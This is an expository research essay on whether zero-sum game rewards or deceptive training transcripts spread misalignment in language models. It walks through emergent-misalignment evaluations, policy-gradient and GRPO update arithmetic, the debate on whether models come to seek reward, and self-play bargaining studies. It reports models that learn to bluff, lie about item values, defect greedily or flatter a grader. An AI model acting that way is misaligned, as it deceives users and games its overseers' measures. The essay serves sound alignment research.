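# Zero-sum rewards and deceptive transcripts as sources of broad misalignment in language models

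## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from games as well as from questions and answers. A developer could train one to win Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players see only their own digits and bid on how many times a given digit appears across all hands. A false bid can win the round. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an agent called Solly that learned the game by playing against itself, and treats its bids as claims meant to mislead opponents about its hand. Solly only plays Liar's Poker. A language model with the same training would also answer ordinary questions, such as how to raise some money before the end of the month, and the training might or might not change those answers.

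Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or deceptive behaviour on unrelated prompts that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, with a model they had trained to write insecure code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained the chat model GPT-4o to give wrong advice on car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to get money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Before that training, GPT-4o had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

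In competitive training, a model that learns to win by bluffing is rewarded for its opponent's loss and also becomes more likely to write misleading text. Either the reward or the misleading text could be the carrier, meaning the part of the training setup through which a disposition spreads to behaviour outside the training task.

The reward hypothesis is that rewarding a model for an opponent's loss teaches it hostility or indifference to others, which then shows in its answers to people who are not its opponents. The transcript hypothesis is that what spreads depends on the text that training makes more likely. A model that wins through lies, threats and contempt would then carry some of that behavior into other conversations, while a model that wins through sober estimates of probability would not, even if its opponent loses badly.

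The two hypotheses make different predictions in simple cases. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, like Liar's Poker, but a player can win it without lying. The reward hypothesis predicts some misalignment after training on tic-tac-toe, and the transcript hypothesis predicts none. The predictions are reversed for a model trained to reproduce lies without an opponent. The hypotheses could also both be partly right. If a game rewards lying, the reward leads the model to learn to lie, and the lies may then cause misalignment outside the game.

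### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes in prompts paired with finished answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the loss

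L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This formula has no term for the quality of the answer, so a lie in the training data is a target just as a true statement is.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using prompts and a scoring rule, without example answers. The model samples its own answers, the rule gives each a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, usually with a formula called the policy gradient. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, point out that a single number carries much less information than a set of written answers. A reward for winning at Liar's Poker doesn't specify how to win, so the possible strategies have to come from what the model already tends to write.

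Training can also be on-policy, using text that the current model produced, or off-policy, using text from another source. RL on a model's own answers is on-policy. SFT is usually off-policy, because a person or a different model wrote the answers. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also ran SFT on answers sampled from the same model they then trained, to bring it closer to RL. So when an SFT experiment and an RL experiment give different results, the reward and the source of the text are both possible reasons.

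### Games, rewards and transcripts

A reward is zero-sum when one player's gain equals the other's loss. In the text games of *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a win earns +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The games include placing marks on a grid, betting with hidden information, and bargaining over resources whose value to each player is private. *GameSmith* uses self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Li and colleagues first train a smaller model with SFT on games that a larger model played against itself, then with RL on the smaller model's own games.

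The transcript is the full text of a training episode: the prompt, the model's reasoning, its messages and its moves. For each decision in their SFT data, Li and colleagues record the rules, what the player can currently see and the required format, followed by the player's reasoning and chosen action. Two players of Liar's Poker can make the same false bid and collect the same reward, one after dryly calculating the odds and the other after writing with relish about fooling an opponent it calls an idiot. Only the transcript hypothesis distinguishes between these two episodes.

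How much text counts as deceptive depends on the definition. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines deception to include making false claims, hiding information, and using wording that invites a false belief. Under this broad definition, almost any game with hidden cards involves some deception, including bluffs that the rules permit and every player expects. Measuring how much deceptive language a transcript contains, and of what kind, is therefore more useful than sorting games into honest and dishonest ones.

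### How researchers measure emergent misalignment

Most studies use some version of the procedure that Betley and colleagues introduced. Dubiński and colleagues document it step by step. In their basic test, they ask the trained model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training task. For example, they ask how to make a quick buck, and they offer to grant the model a wish. They sample 100 answers to each question because a model's answers vary and the harmful ones may be rare. A second language model, the grader (here GPT-4o), reads each question with its answer and gives two scores from 0 to 100. The alignment score rates how well the answer fits human values. The coherence score rates whether the answer makes sense as a reply, even if it is wrong or nasty.

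The researchers then discard answers that consist of computer code, answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, and answers for which the grader returned no alignment number, such as clear refusals. Among the rest, an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned:

misalignment rate = (remaining answers with alignment below 30) ÷ (all remaining answers).

The coherence check is needed because fine-tuning can damage a model's fluency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a grader looking for endorsement of harm will also mark down garbled text, so without the check a broken model would be mistaken for a malicious one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that if many answers fail the check and are discarded, the rate describes only a smaller and possibly skewed set. Wang and colleagues sample new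 answers to replace incoherent ones.

The resulting percentage depends on the procedure as well as the model, sometimes heavily. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored a fixed set of answers from a model that other researchers had trained on a legal data set. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when an alignment score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.00% when it did. About 15% of the answers scored exactly 30, evidently because the grader tended to give round scores. When they instead averaged over the probabilities that the grader assigned to each possible score, the rate was 32.71% under either rule. Changing the grader also changed the rate for the same answers.

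The grader's instructions may also affect its scores. The usual prompt describes the evaluator as worried that the model might be harmful, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this wording skews the scores. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a plainer request for a rating but keeps the same cut-offs, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing under both prompts.

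The choice of questions can also distort the results. With only eight, a model that often goes wrong on one topic can have the same overall rate of bad answers as one that occasionally goes wrong on all of them. A question can also fall inside the training domain by accident. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a model that learned to give risky financial advice. When it answers a question about making a quick buck with more of the same advice, that isn't emergent misalignment. The study adds a check that each answer lies outside the training domain. The bluffing model needs a similar check, because a tip about hustling at cards would only reflect its training on the game, while a plan to defraud pensioners would suggest broader misalignment.

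Hao and Andrews (2026), in *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found a related problem when they read the flagged answers themselves. A model recently trained on fiction answered a serious safety question in a florid storytelling voice, and the standard grader marked the reply as misaligned. They would reserve the word "emergent" for something closer to a change of personality. By that standard, if a model trained heavily on Liar's Poker replied in the form of a bid, that wouldn't count as emergent misalignment either.

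Definitions of misalignment also differ in ways that matter for the reward hypothesis. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent to harm or control humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere wish for more power. Their definition would cover hostility but might not cover simple indifference to other people.

Deception poses the most serious measurement problem for this subject. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that scores deception and seven other behaviours separately, and compares each fine-tuned model with its original version. Across 104 combinations of model and training data, the rate from the usual eight questions accounted for 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment but only 28% of the variation in deception. If bluffing taught a model to lie to its users without making it hateful, those eight questions could miss most of the change.

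Comparisons within one study are more reliable than the percentages themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares 75 training runs with matched baselines at several alignment thresholds from 20 to 40. At each threshold tested, more than 96% of the runs differed from their baselines in the same direction. A difference between two models that the same team scored in the same way is therefore better evidence than a difference between figures from two papers.

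### The missing experiment

No study found so far varies the zero-sum reward and the deceptiveness of the text independently and then measures behaviour outside the game. Such a study would need four versions of one model. Two would train for a zero-sum reward, one in a game that requires lying and one in a game that doesn't. The other two would train for a reward that takes nothing from anyone else, one by writing comparably deceptive text and the other by writing comparably honest text. All four would then answer the same questions, unrelated to their training. Higher misalignment in both zero-sum versions would favour the reward hypothesis, and higher misalignment in both deceptive versions would favour the transcript hypothesis. If misalignment rose only in the version with both features, neither hypothesis alone would explain the result.

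The design is difficult because in RL the reward affects which text the model learns to produce. A model rewarded for beating a gullible opponent will tend to learn to fool that opponent, so the experimenters would have to keep the language the same while changing the reward. Most work on competitive training has had other aims. Li and colleagues, for instance, test their models outside the games on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, which are not designed to detect hostile or dishonest replies to people seeking advice.

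The evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind settles a narrower point. SFT on bad answers produces misalignment without an opponent or a reward, so a zero-sum reward is not necessary, though one might still add to the effect. RL with a grader that favours bad answers adds a reward but still has no loser. Experiments that keep the bad behaviour but change the prompt around it bear most directly on the transcript hypothesis. Cases in which misalignment passes through harmless-looking data also test that hypothesis, because they would show that visible lies and threats are not necessary. Studies of competitive payoffs can establish whether rivalry makes a model's language more deceptive, as it must if a zero-sum reward is to cause harm through the transcript.

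## What a zero-sum reward contributes to a training update

After a game of Liar's Poker, the training program gives the learning algorithm one number per player, perhaps +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The reward hypothesis is true only if these numbers change the model in a way that the text of the game alone wouldn't. Whether they can do so depends on how the algorithm uses them.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

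The usual RL algorithms for language models descend from a rule in Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams considered a network that produces its output partly at random and then receives a single number, r, as an evaluation. After each trial the rule changes every weight w by

Δw = α (r − b) ∂log p(y | x)/∂w.

Here x is the input, y is the output the network produced, and p(y | x) is the probability it gave that output. The derivative measures how quickly log p(y | x) rises as w increases. The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets the size of the step. The baseline b is a reference level for the reward, such as an average of recent rewards. The network becomes more likely to produce y again if r is above b, and less likely if r is below b.

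The rule follows from a short calculation. The expected reward J is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its reward:

J = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y).

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

∂J/∂w = Σ_y r(y) ∂p(y | x)/∂w = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y) ∂log p(y | x)/∂w.

The last expression is an average over outputs that the network samples, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. The baseline drops out of the average because its contribution is b Σ_y ∂p(y | x)/∂w, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to one. This only works if b doesn't depend on the sampled output. Williams proved that the average change in the weights then points in a direction that increases the expected reward.

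The calculation doesn't take a derivative of r. It depends on how the output's probability changes with the weights, but not on how the reward was determined.

For a language model, log p(y | x) is a sum of one term per token, and Williams covered the corresponding case of an episode with many steps and one reward at the end. A game also has an opponent, so Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole game as a product of each player's choice probabilities and the game's transition probabilities between states. If the opponent is a separate model, only the learner's choices depend on the learner's weights. The update therefore makes the learner's words and moves more or less likely, with the opponent's messages and the rules affecting it as context.

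Write g(τ) for the gradient of the log-probability of the learner's own tokens in a transcript τ, meaning the list of derivatives for all the weights, and A for the advantage, r − b. The update is then

Δw = α A g(τ).

SFT fits the same formula. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes SFT as giving every training sample a weight of one, whereas Williams's algorithm weights each sample by its reward, which can be negative. SFT on a transcript and RL on the same transcript with A = 1 push the model's parameters in the same direction.

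### Comparing games within a group

The baseline in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the average reward of several attempts at the same question. The model answers each question G times, 64 in the case of *DeepSeekMath*, and answer i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where mean(R) is the group's average reward and std(R) its standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from that average. When the reward comes only at the end, every token of the answer receives the same Aᵢ. A sneer in a winning transcript gets as much credit as the winning move.

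Suppose a model plays eight games from the same starting position and wins two. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the wins have an advantage of about +1.73 and the losses about −0.58. Scoring a loss as 0 instead of −1 doesn't change these advantages, or what the model learns from them, because subtracting the mean reward removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale.

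If the model wins all eight games, the rewards are all the same, so their standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, leaves out groups with identical rewards, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

The full GRPO objective contains two safeguards. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that produced the sample. It then maximises

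min(ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β D,

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2, so that one batch of samples can't move a token's probability very far. D estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. On the first step after sampling, ρ equals 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient of the first part is Williams's rule with Aᵢ in place of r − b. Neither safeguard depends on what the reward was for.

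The length of an answer does affect the size of the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that dividing by the number of tokens in an answer reduces the weight of each token in a long answer. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token transcript gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token transcript gets −0.001. Training would then discourage each token of a long, losing attempt at manipulation less than each token of a short one. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, which leaves Rᵢ − mean(R).

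If two training runs have the same current weights, settings, sampled transcript and advantages, their updates are the same, even if one run rewards ruining an opponent and the other rewards solving a puzzle with a partner. The model's internal activity is also the same in both runs, because the text and the weights determine it. The purpose of the reward can therefore affect the update only through the transcript and the advantages.

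This rules out a literal version of the reward hypothesis, in which rewarding a model for someone's loss changes the model in a way that doesn't depend on what it wrote. It doesn't show that competitive rewards are harmless. Two rewards can give different advantages to the same transcripts, so the models trained on them will be writing different things after thousands of updates. The prompt also usually states the rules, so the transcript normally includes the fact that one player gains from another's loss.

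### Scoring well and beating the opponent

Let X be the model's own score and Y its opponent's. A developer could reward X, which gives the model no direct reason to care about Y, or X − Y, which pays it for every point the opponent loses. In a constant-sum game the two choices train the model identically. If X + Y = c in every game, then

X − Y = X − (c − X) = 2X − c.

The relative score is twice the model's own score, minus a constant. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation, which has also doubled, removes the factor of two.

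Suppose four games end with scores (X, Y) of (7, 3), (6, 4), (4, 6) and (3, 7). X's own scores average 5 and differ from that average by +2, +1, −1 and −2. Dividing these differences by their standard deviation, about 1.58, gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. X's relative scores (X − Y) are +4, +2, −2 and −4, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.16, so they give the same advantages. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so under it the relative scores give advantages twice as large, which is equivalent to doubling the learning rate.

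With three or more players, the same argument holds for the model's score minus the combined score of everyone else. The argument fails for the model's margin over one chosen rival, because the model can improve that margin by helping a third player take the rival's points.

In chess, tic-tac-toe or two-player poker without a house fee, an experimenter can't test the reward hypothesis by changing the reward code from "score as much as you can" to "beat your opponent by as much as you can" while leaving the prompt alone. A cooperative reward doesn't work either, because the players' total score, X + Y, is the same after every game. Every advantage is therefore zero or undefined, and the model gets no signal.

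The choice matters when the total can vary, as in bargaining games such as Deal or No Deal, where a bad agreement can leave both sides with little. The table covers four games with scores (6, 4), (6, 2), (4, 6) and (4, 0), and gives each transcript's advantage before division by the standard deviation. The last column uses the joint score, a reward that Piche and colleagues also consider, which gives every player the sum of all players' rewards.

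| Scores (X, Y) | Rewarding X | Rewarding X − Y | Rewarding X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| (6, 2) | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| (4, 6) | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| (4, 0) | −1 | +2 | −4 |

In the game that ended (4, 0), the model did poorly and its opponent got nothing. Rewarding the model's own score discourages that transcript. Rewarding the relative score encourages it as strongly as the game that ended (6, 2), although the model earned two fewer points. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.45 for the relative scores, changes the sizes of these effects but not their signs. The relative reward also discourages the (4, 6) game most, even though the model earned the same four points as in the (4, 0) game.

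Rewarding a model for an opponent's loss can therefore teach it spite, in the narrow sense of accepting a lower score to lower someone else's. The reward does this by changing which transcripts the model learns from, which happens only if the game allows such outcomes and the model sometimes produces them.

### Harm without harmful words

The model can be polite throughout the (4, 0) transcript. For example, in a game where two players divide some tools and each can throw items away, the model might write, "Let's keep this simple," and discard the two tools its opponent needs. The rules in the prompt include what the tools are worth to the opponent, so a capable model can still work out what the move does.

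Training on that transcript with a positive advantage makes the move more likely in similar situations. The formula doesn't determine how the model will generalise from it, because the same transcript and reward are consistent with different reasons for choosing the move. If the model chooses the move partly through an internal representation of the opponent's loss, the update may strengthen the link between expecting someone's loss and acting to bring it about, and that link could affect conversations outside the game. If the model is following a shallow habit, such as throwing away whatever it doesn't need, the update may strengthen only that habit.

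The transcript hypothesis therefore needs a broad definition of "text". If the hypothesis covered only lies, threats and contempt, a player who was polite but destructive would be evidence against it. A transcript as defined here includes moves, which can have a meaning that their wording doesn't show. Removing every hostile phrase from the messages but leaving the destructive moves in place would test only the effect of the wording.

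Since every token in a transcript gets the same advantage, a model that insults its opponent while winning becomes slightly more likely to insult opponents in later games. This mostly cancels out over many games if insults are unrelated to winning, because the model also insults opponents in games it loses. But if insults rattle opponents into making mistakes, they'll appear more often in winning transcripts, and the model will keep learning them.

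### One model on both sides

In self-play, the same weights produce both players' text. SPIRAL, for example, trains a single model in both seats of zero-sum games. Let W be the winner's transcript and L the loser's, each containing what that player could see. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline of zero, the combined update from one game is

Δw = α [g(W) − g(L)].

The update makes the winner's text more likely, and the loser's reward of −1 makes the loser's text less likely. That −1 doesn't separately reinforce the winner for having caused the loss.

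If both players bluffed about equally, the parts of the two gradients that concern bluffing mostly cancel. They don't cancel exactly because the players held different cards and saw different messages. The model then learns from whatever distinguished the winner, which might be better arithmetic. Training reinforces bluffing only to the extent that it appears more often on the winning side.

The loser's text also matters for misalignment. If a player truthfully reveals that it has a weak hand and its opponent uses the information to win, the update makes that disclosure less likely. If a player loses because it believed a false bid, the update makes trust less likely. Self-play could thus teach secrecy and suspicion even if the winner never wrote anything hostile. When an update makes a sentence less likely, the lost probability moves to other continuations, which might be silence, a vague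 remark or a lie, depending on the model.

The advantage of telling a particular lie should also shrink as training goes on, and may disappear, because the copy that falls for the lie is trained not to. The lie would keep earning reward against a fixed, gullible opponent. Piche and colleagues set the opponent in each game to be either the current model or an earlier copy from a stored set, so that the model doesn't become good only at beating recent versions of itself. In a game that rewards deception, this would also keep some opponents that are easier to deceive.

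Their advantage calculation suits games with several turns. They start a group of K games from the same random seed, so that each game begins in the same situation, and subtract the average return of the other K − 1 games from each game's return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leaving a game out of its own baseline gives the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by K/(K − 1), so the arithmetic in the table still applies apart from that factor.

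### How little a win specifies

A win-or-loss signal carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If the model wins with probability p, the average information per game is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a win-or-loss reward is 1 bit when the model wins half its games, about 0.47 bits when it wins 90%, and about 0.08 bits when it wins 99%. Allowing draws raises the maximum to about 1.58 bits.

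A written answer can contain far more. Patel uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example. Choosing one of 32,000 equally likely tokens takes about 15 bits, so an answer of 200 tokens could contain up to about 3,000. That is a ceiling, because ordinary language is predictable. For a model that gives a token the probability q, the token carries −log₂ q bits, and a word the model fully expected carries none. But even if the model had given every token in the answer a probability of one half, 200 tokens would carry 200 bits. (On-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores each token that a student writes, is also a much denser signal than a final result.)

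In RL, the model writes a transcript and the reward scores it. Most of the detail in the update comes from the transcript. A strategy that the model never samples can't receive a positive advantage. SFT doesn't have this restriction because its examples can contain answers that the model would almost never produce.

Small signals can still add up. Suppose a model bluffs in half its games, winning 60% of those and 40% of the games it plays honestly. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The average advantage is then (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.2 for the bluffing games and −0.2 for the honest ones. Because 40% of the bluffs fail, you can't tell from any single game that bluffing helps, but over thousands of games the model will come to bluff more. If both styles won equally often, their average advantages would be zero and training on this reward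 would favour neither.

The effect of competitive training therefore depends heavily on the model's initial habits. If a model starts with several honest ways to win, training can reinforce honest play. A model without them may find deception first, even with the same game and reward.

### Does a model come to want its reward?

In the account so far, reward is applied to the model after it acts. People often describe RL as if the model were trying to get reward. On that description, a model trained on zero-sum games would want its opponents to lose because their losses increase its reward.

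Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this picture is usually wrong for policy-gradient training. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot more likely to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. The robot might later learn, correctly, that pressing the button causes updates. But seeking the button has never been reinforced, and the robot's existing tendencies are to collect trash, so Turner sees no reason for it to reach for the button.

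Turner argues that training selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward as much as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If the goal in a maze is also the only red object, then selecting for reward selects both for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it.

Turner's argument means that rewarding the bluffing model for an opponent's loss doesn't automatically make it want other people to lose. Winning at Liar's Poker goes along with counting digits well, judging when a bid is implausible, and misleading people. Training could strengthen any of these.

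Turner limited the claim. He expected reward to become a weaker, secondary motive in some agents, and he wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he hadn't yet analysed. He had earlier written that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that wording, saying it was not generally true of policy gradients, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. The new wording is closer to Williams's rule, which changes the weights to raise the action's probability, whether or not the original reason for the action gets stronger.

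Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the main reply in the comments that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than a policy of trying to do the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-directed policy over time. The two policies behave differently when the reward doesn't accurately measure success at the task. For example, a model that tries to write a correct program and one that tries to pass the tests behave alike until the tests contain a mistake.

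Much of the exchange that followed was about how often this happens. An agent never tries every possible action. Christiano doubted that this would lead it to pursue the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent could settle on the task early, while reward and task completion still coincided, and then steer away from experiences that would change its aims. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible for training on human feedback, where a model can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a general pressure towards simpler solutions, could outweigh a small difference in reward.

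Christiano's reply seems stronger for today's language models than for Turner's robot. A model that has read about reinforcement learning can start training already able to think about rewards, and if those thoughts help it succeed, Turner's own account implies that training will reinforce them. The experiments on RL with bad answers give some evidence about whether trained models seek reward.

A model that seeks reward could infer that it gains when its opponent loses, and act on that inference. The reward's meaning could then affect the model's behavior in a way that the update formula alone doesn't provide. Even if the model didn't write the inference down in the transcript, it could still affect the choice of moves, and a reader looking only for hostile language would miss it. Outside the game, a model that wants a high score might try to please whoever it thinks is grading the conversation.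 That could make it flattering or dishonest, but it wouldn't necessarily make it want to harm people.

### When the reward contains no information

A reward can change a model even when it is unrelated to the model's answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with randomly assigned rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Rewards negatively correlated with correctness could also improve some models' results.

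The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which favours behaviour that was already likely after pretraining. Without clipping, the random pushes should cancel, because every possible answer has an average advantage of zero when rewards are independent of the text. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and the incentive to lower it once it reaches 0.8 times. For a token that started at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping can only limit decreases. A token that started at 0.1 has reachable limits in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Random pushes can therefore make common tokens more likely. This requires more than one step on the same batch of samples, because ρ, the ratio of new to old probability,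 is exactly 1 on the first step.

Other researchers have questioned the size and source of the gains. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review with the same title as the paper, notes that the random and incorrect rewards didn't work for two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. It also cites a criticism that the starting accuracy may have been 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. If the final accuracy is right, the higher starting figure would reduce the gain to about 6.5 points from random rewards and about 14.2 from correct rewards.

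The prompt format could account for a gap of that size. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 without any RL, and the model scored 50.6% with its standard chat template and 69.0% with no template. Some of what looks like learning may therefore be the model recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

Another criticism is that the model had already seen the test material in earlier training, which is known as contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to contamination and re-examines random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts that rely on memorised answers, and traces these shortcuts to particular layers of the network. Its tests of the model's internals treat questions that the model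 got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked. This partly assumes the conclusion, since the model could have started answering those questions correctly for another reason.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used RL training problems from data sets not listed among the training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. It concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, the spread of the model's probability across possible next tokens, rather than exploiting information in the reward. Even if the training problems were new to the model, the test problems may not have been, so contamination could still explain part of the original gain. On either account, the model learned no mathematics from the random reward and only became more likely to use something it had already learned.

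The same could happen to bad behaviour. If a model misled people more often after self-play on a zero-sum game, RL might have amplified a habit it already had, with the competitive reward contributing little. Comparing the model before and after training can't show whether the competitive reward caused the increase. Training on the same game with results assigned by coin toss could help, but this would need repeating on more than one family of models because Qwen and Llama responded so differently to the same meaningless rewards.

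## What competitive payoffs change in play and in language

A zero-sum reward can affect a model only through the transcripts it reinforces, so its effects depend on what competition leads models to write and do. The cleanest evidence would come from changing only a game's payoff. Experiments with the bargaining game Deal or No Deal come close.

### One bargaining game with three payoffs

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to itself, and neither can score more than 10 points. They exchange messages, and then each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists together match the pool, the players score X and Y. If they don't, both score zero. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gave player 1 the reward

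R₁ = X + λY

and player 2 the reward Y + λX. Setting λ to 0, 1 or −1 rewards a player's own score, the joint score or its relative score, and the last makes the game zero-sum.

Changing λ also changes which deals are worth making. Suppose a deal is worth 7 points to Ann and 4 to Ben. Ben's reward is 4 at λ = 0 and 11 at λ = 1, but at λ = −1 it is −3, so he should refuse and get 0. A player with a zero-sum reward should therefore reject any deal that it knows favours the other side, so two fully informed players could agree only on an exact tie. Under milder rivalry, Ben could still gain from the deal. He would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 at λ = −0.5 and break even at λ = −4/7. Liao and colleagues tested only the values −1, 0 and 1.

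Their training alternated between play and SFT. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, played 500 games. Each game produced two dialogues, one from each player's point of view. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model on them, a method called filtered behaviour cloning. In the update formula, a dialogue has a weight of one if its reward beat the average and zero if it didn't, so training never pushes the model away from bad dialogues.

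The model's average score against a copy of itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8 at λ = 0 and from 0.7 to 12.1 at λ = 1. The highest possible averages were 7.5 and 15. Its average score with human players also rose, from 0.8 to 4.9 at λ = 0 and from 4.6 to 11.6 at λ = 1.

Little of this improvement came from better bargaining. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or submitted a list that contradicted what it had just said. After training, it reached one in 96.4% of games at λ = 0 and 91.0% at λ = 1. When λ = 0 games with people ended in agreement, scores didn't rise with further training.

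Average rewards in zero-sum self-play are always zero, so Liao and colleagues tested the zero-sum model from each round in 100 games against GPT-4. It didn't improve, and in preliminary games with people it failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time. The model had learned to submit a list of what its opponent should receive. This produced matching lists when two copies played each other, but it didn't work with other players.

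This failure is weak evidence about competition, because the selection rule changed along with the payoff. At λ = −1 the average reward is zero, so the ordinary filter would have kept only the winner's side of unequal deals. If players agreed in 6.8% of games, as they did under the other two payoffs, 500 games would give about 34 deals and at most 34 such dialogues. To get more examples, the researchers also kept zero-scoring dialogues from games that ended in a deal. They attribute the inverted lists to the small number of usable games, which suggests the model had too few good examples.

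Each payoff also had its own system prompt, so a difference between the λ = 0 and λ = 1 models could come from the instructions, the rewards or both. The λ = 0 prompt told the model to maximise its own points, push back on unsatisfactory offers and make sure that its partner would accept the deal. Isolating the effect of the reward would require using the same prompt for all three payoffs and having the models learn the objective from their results.

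Subject to that caution, the language diverged. At λ = 0 the dialogues became shorter and the model used fewer different words, while at λ = 1 they became much longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperating players gain by telling each other everything, and they often saw such players reveal the exact values of their items. At λ = 0, long arguments tended to end without a deal, so the filter removed them.

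Dishonesty didn't increase in either case. The researchers asked GPT-4 to flag messages that lied about an item's value, proposed an impossible split or contradicted the agreement. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% at λ = 0 and from 24% to 4% at λ = 1. By contrast, self-play increased lying in the 2017 experiments that introduced the game. GPT-4's flags cover honest mistakes as well as lies, so the total could fall even if useful lies became slightly more common. The language measurements also cover only λ = 0 and λ = 1, not the zero-sum version.

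### Selfish rewards and greedy play

Piche and colleagues come closer to changing only the reward. They train models with GRPO on each player's own score, and they say their second version differs only in using the joint score.

One of the games Piche and colleagues used is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Piche and colleagues left out the game's name and called the moves A and B so that models couldn't simply recall descriptions of it from pretraining. When rewarded for their own scores, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all started with average rewards above the level of constant defection and drifted down to it during training.

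Under this reward, models gained nothing from an opponent's loss, but they also had no reason to avoid causing one. That was enough to produce greedy play, even though both players ended up worse off. So a model becoming more selfish in a competitive game doesn't show that its reward was zero-sum.

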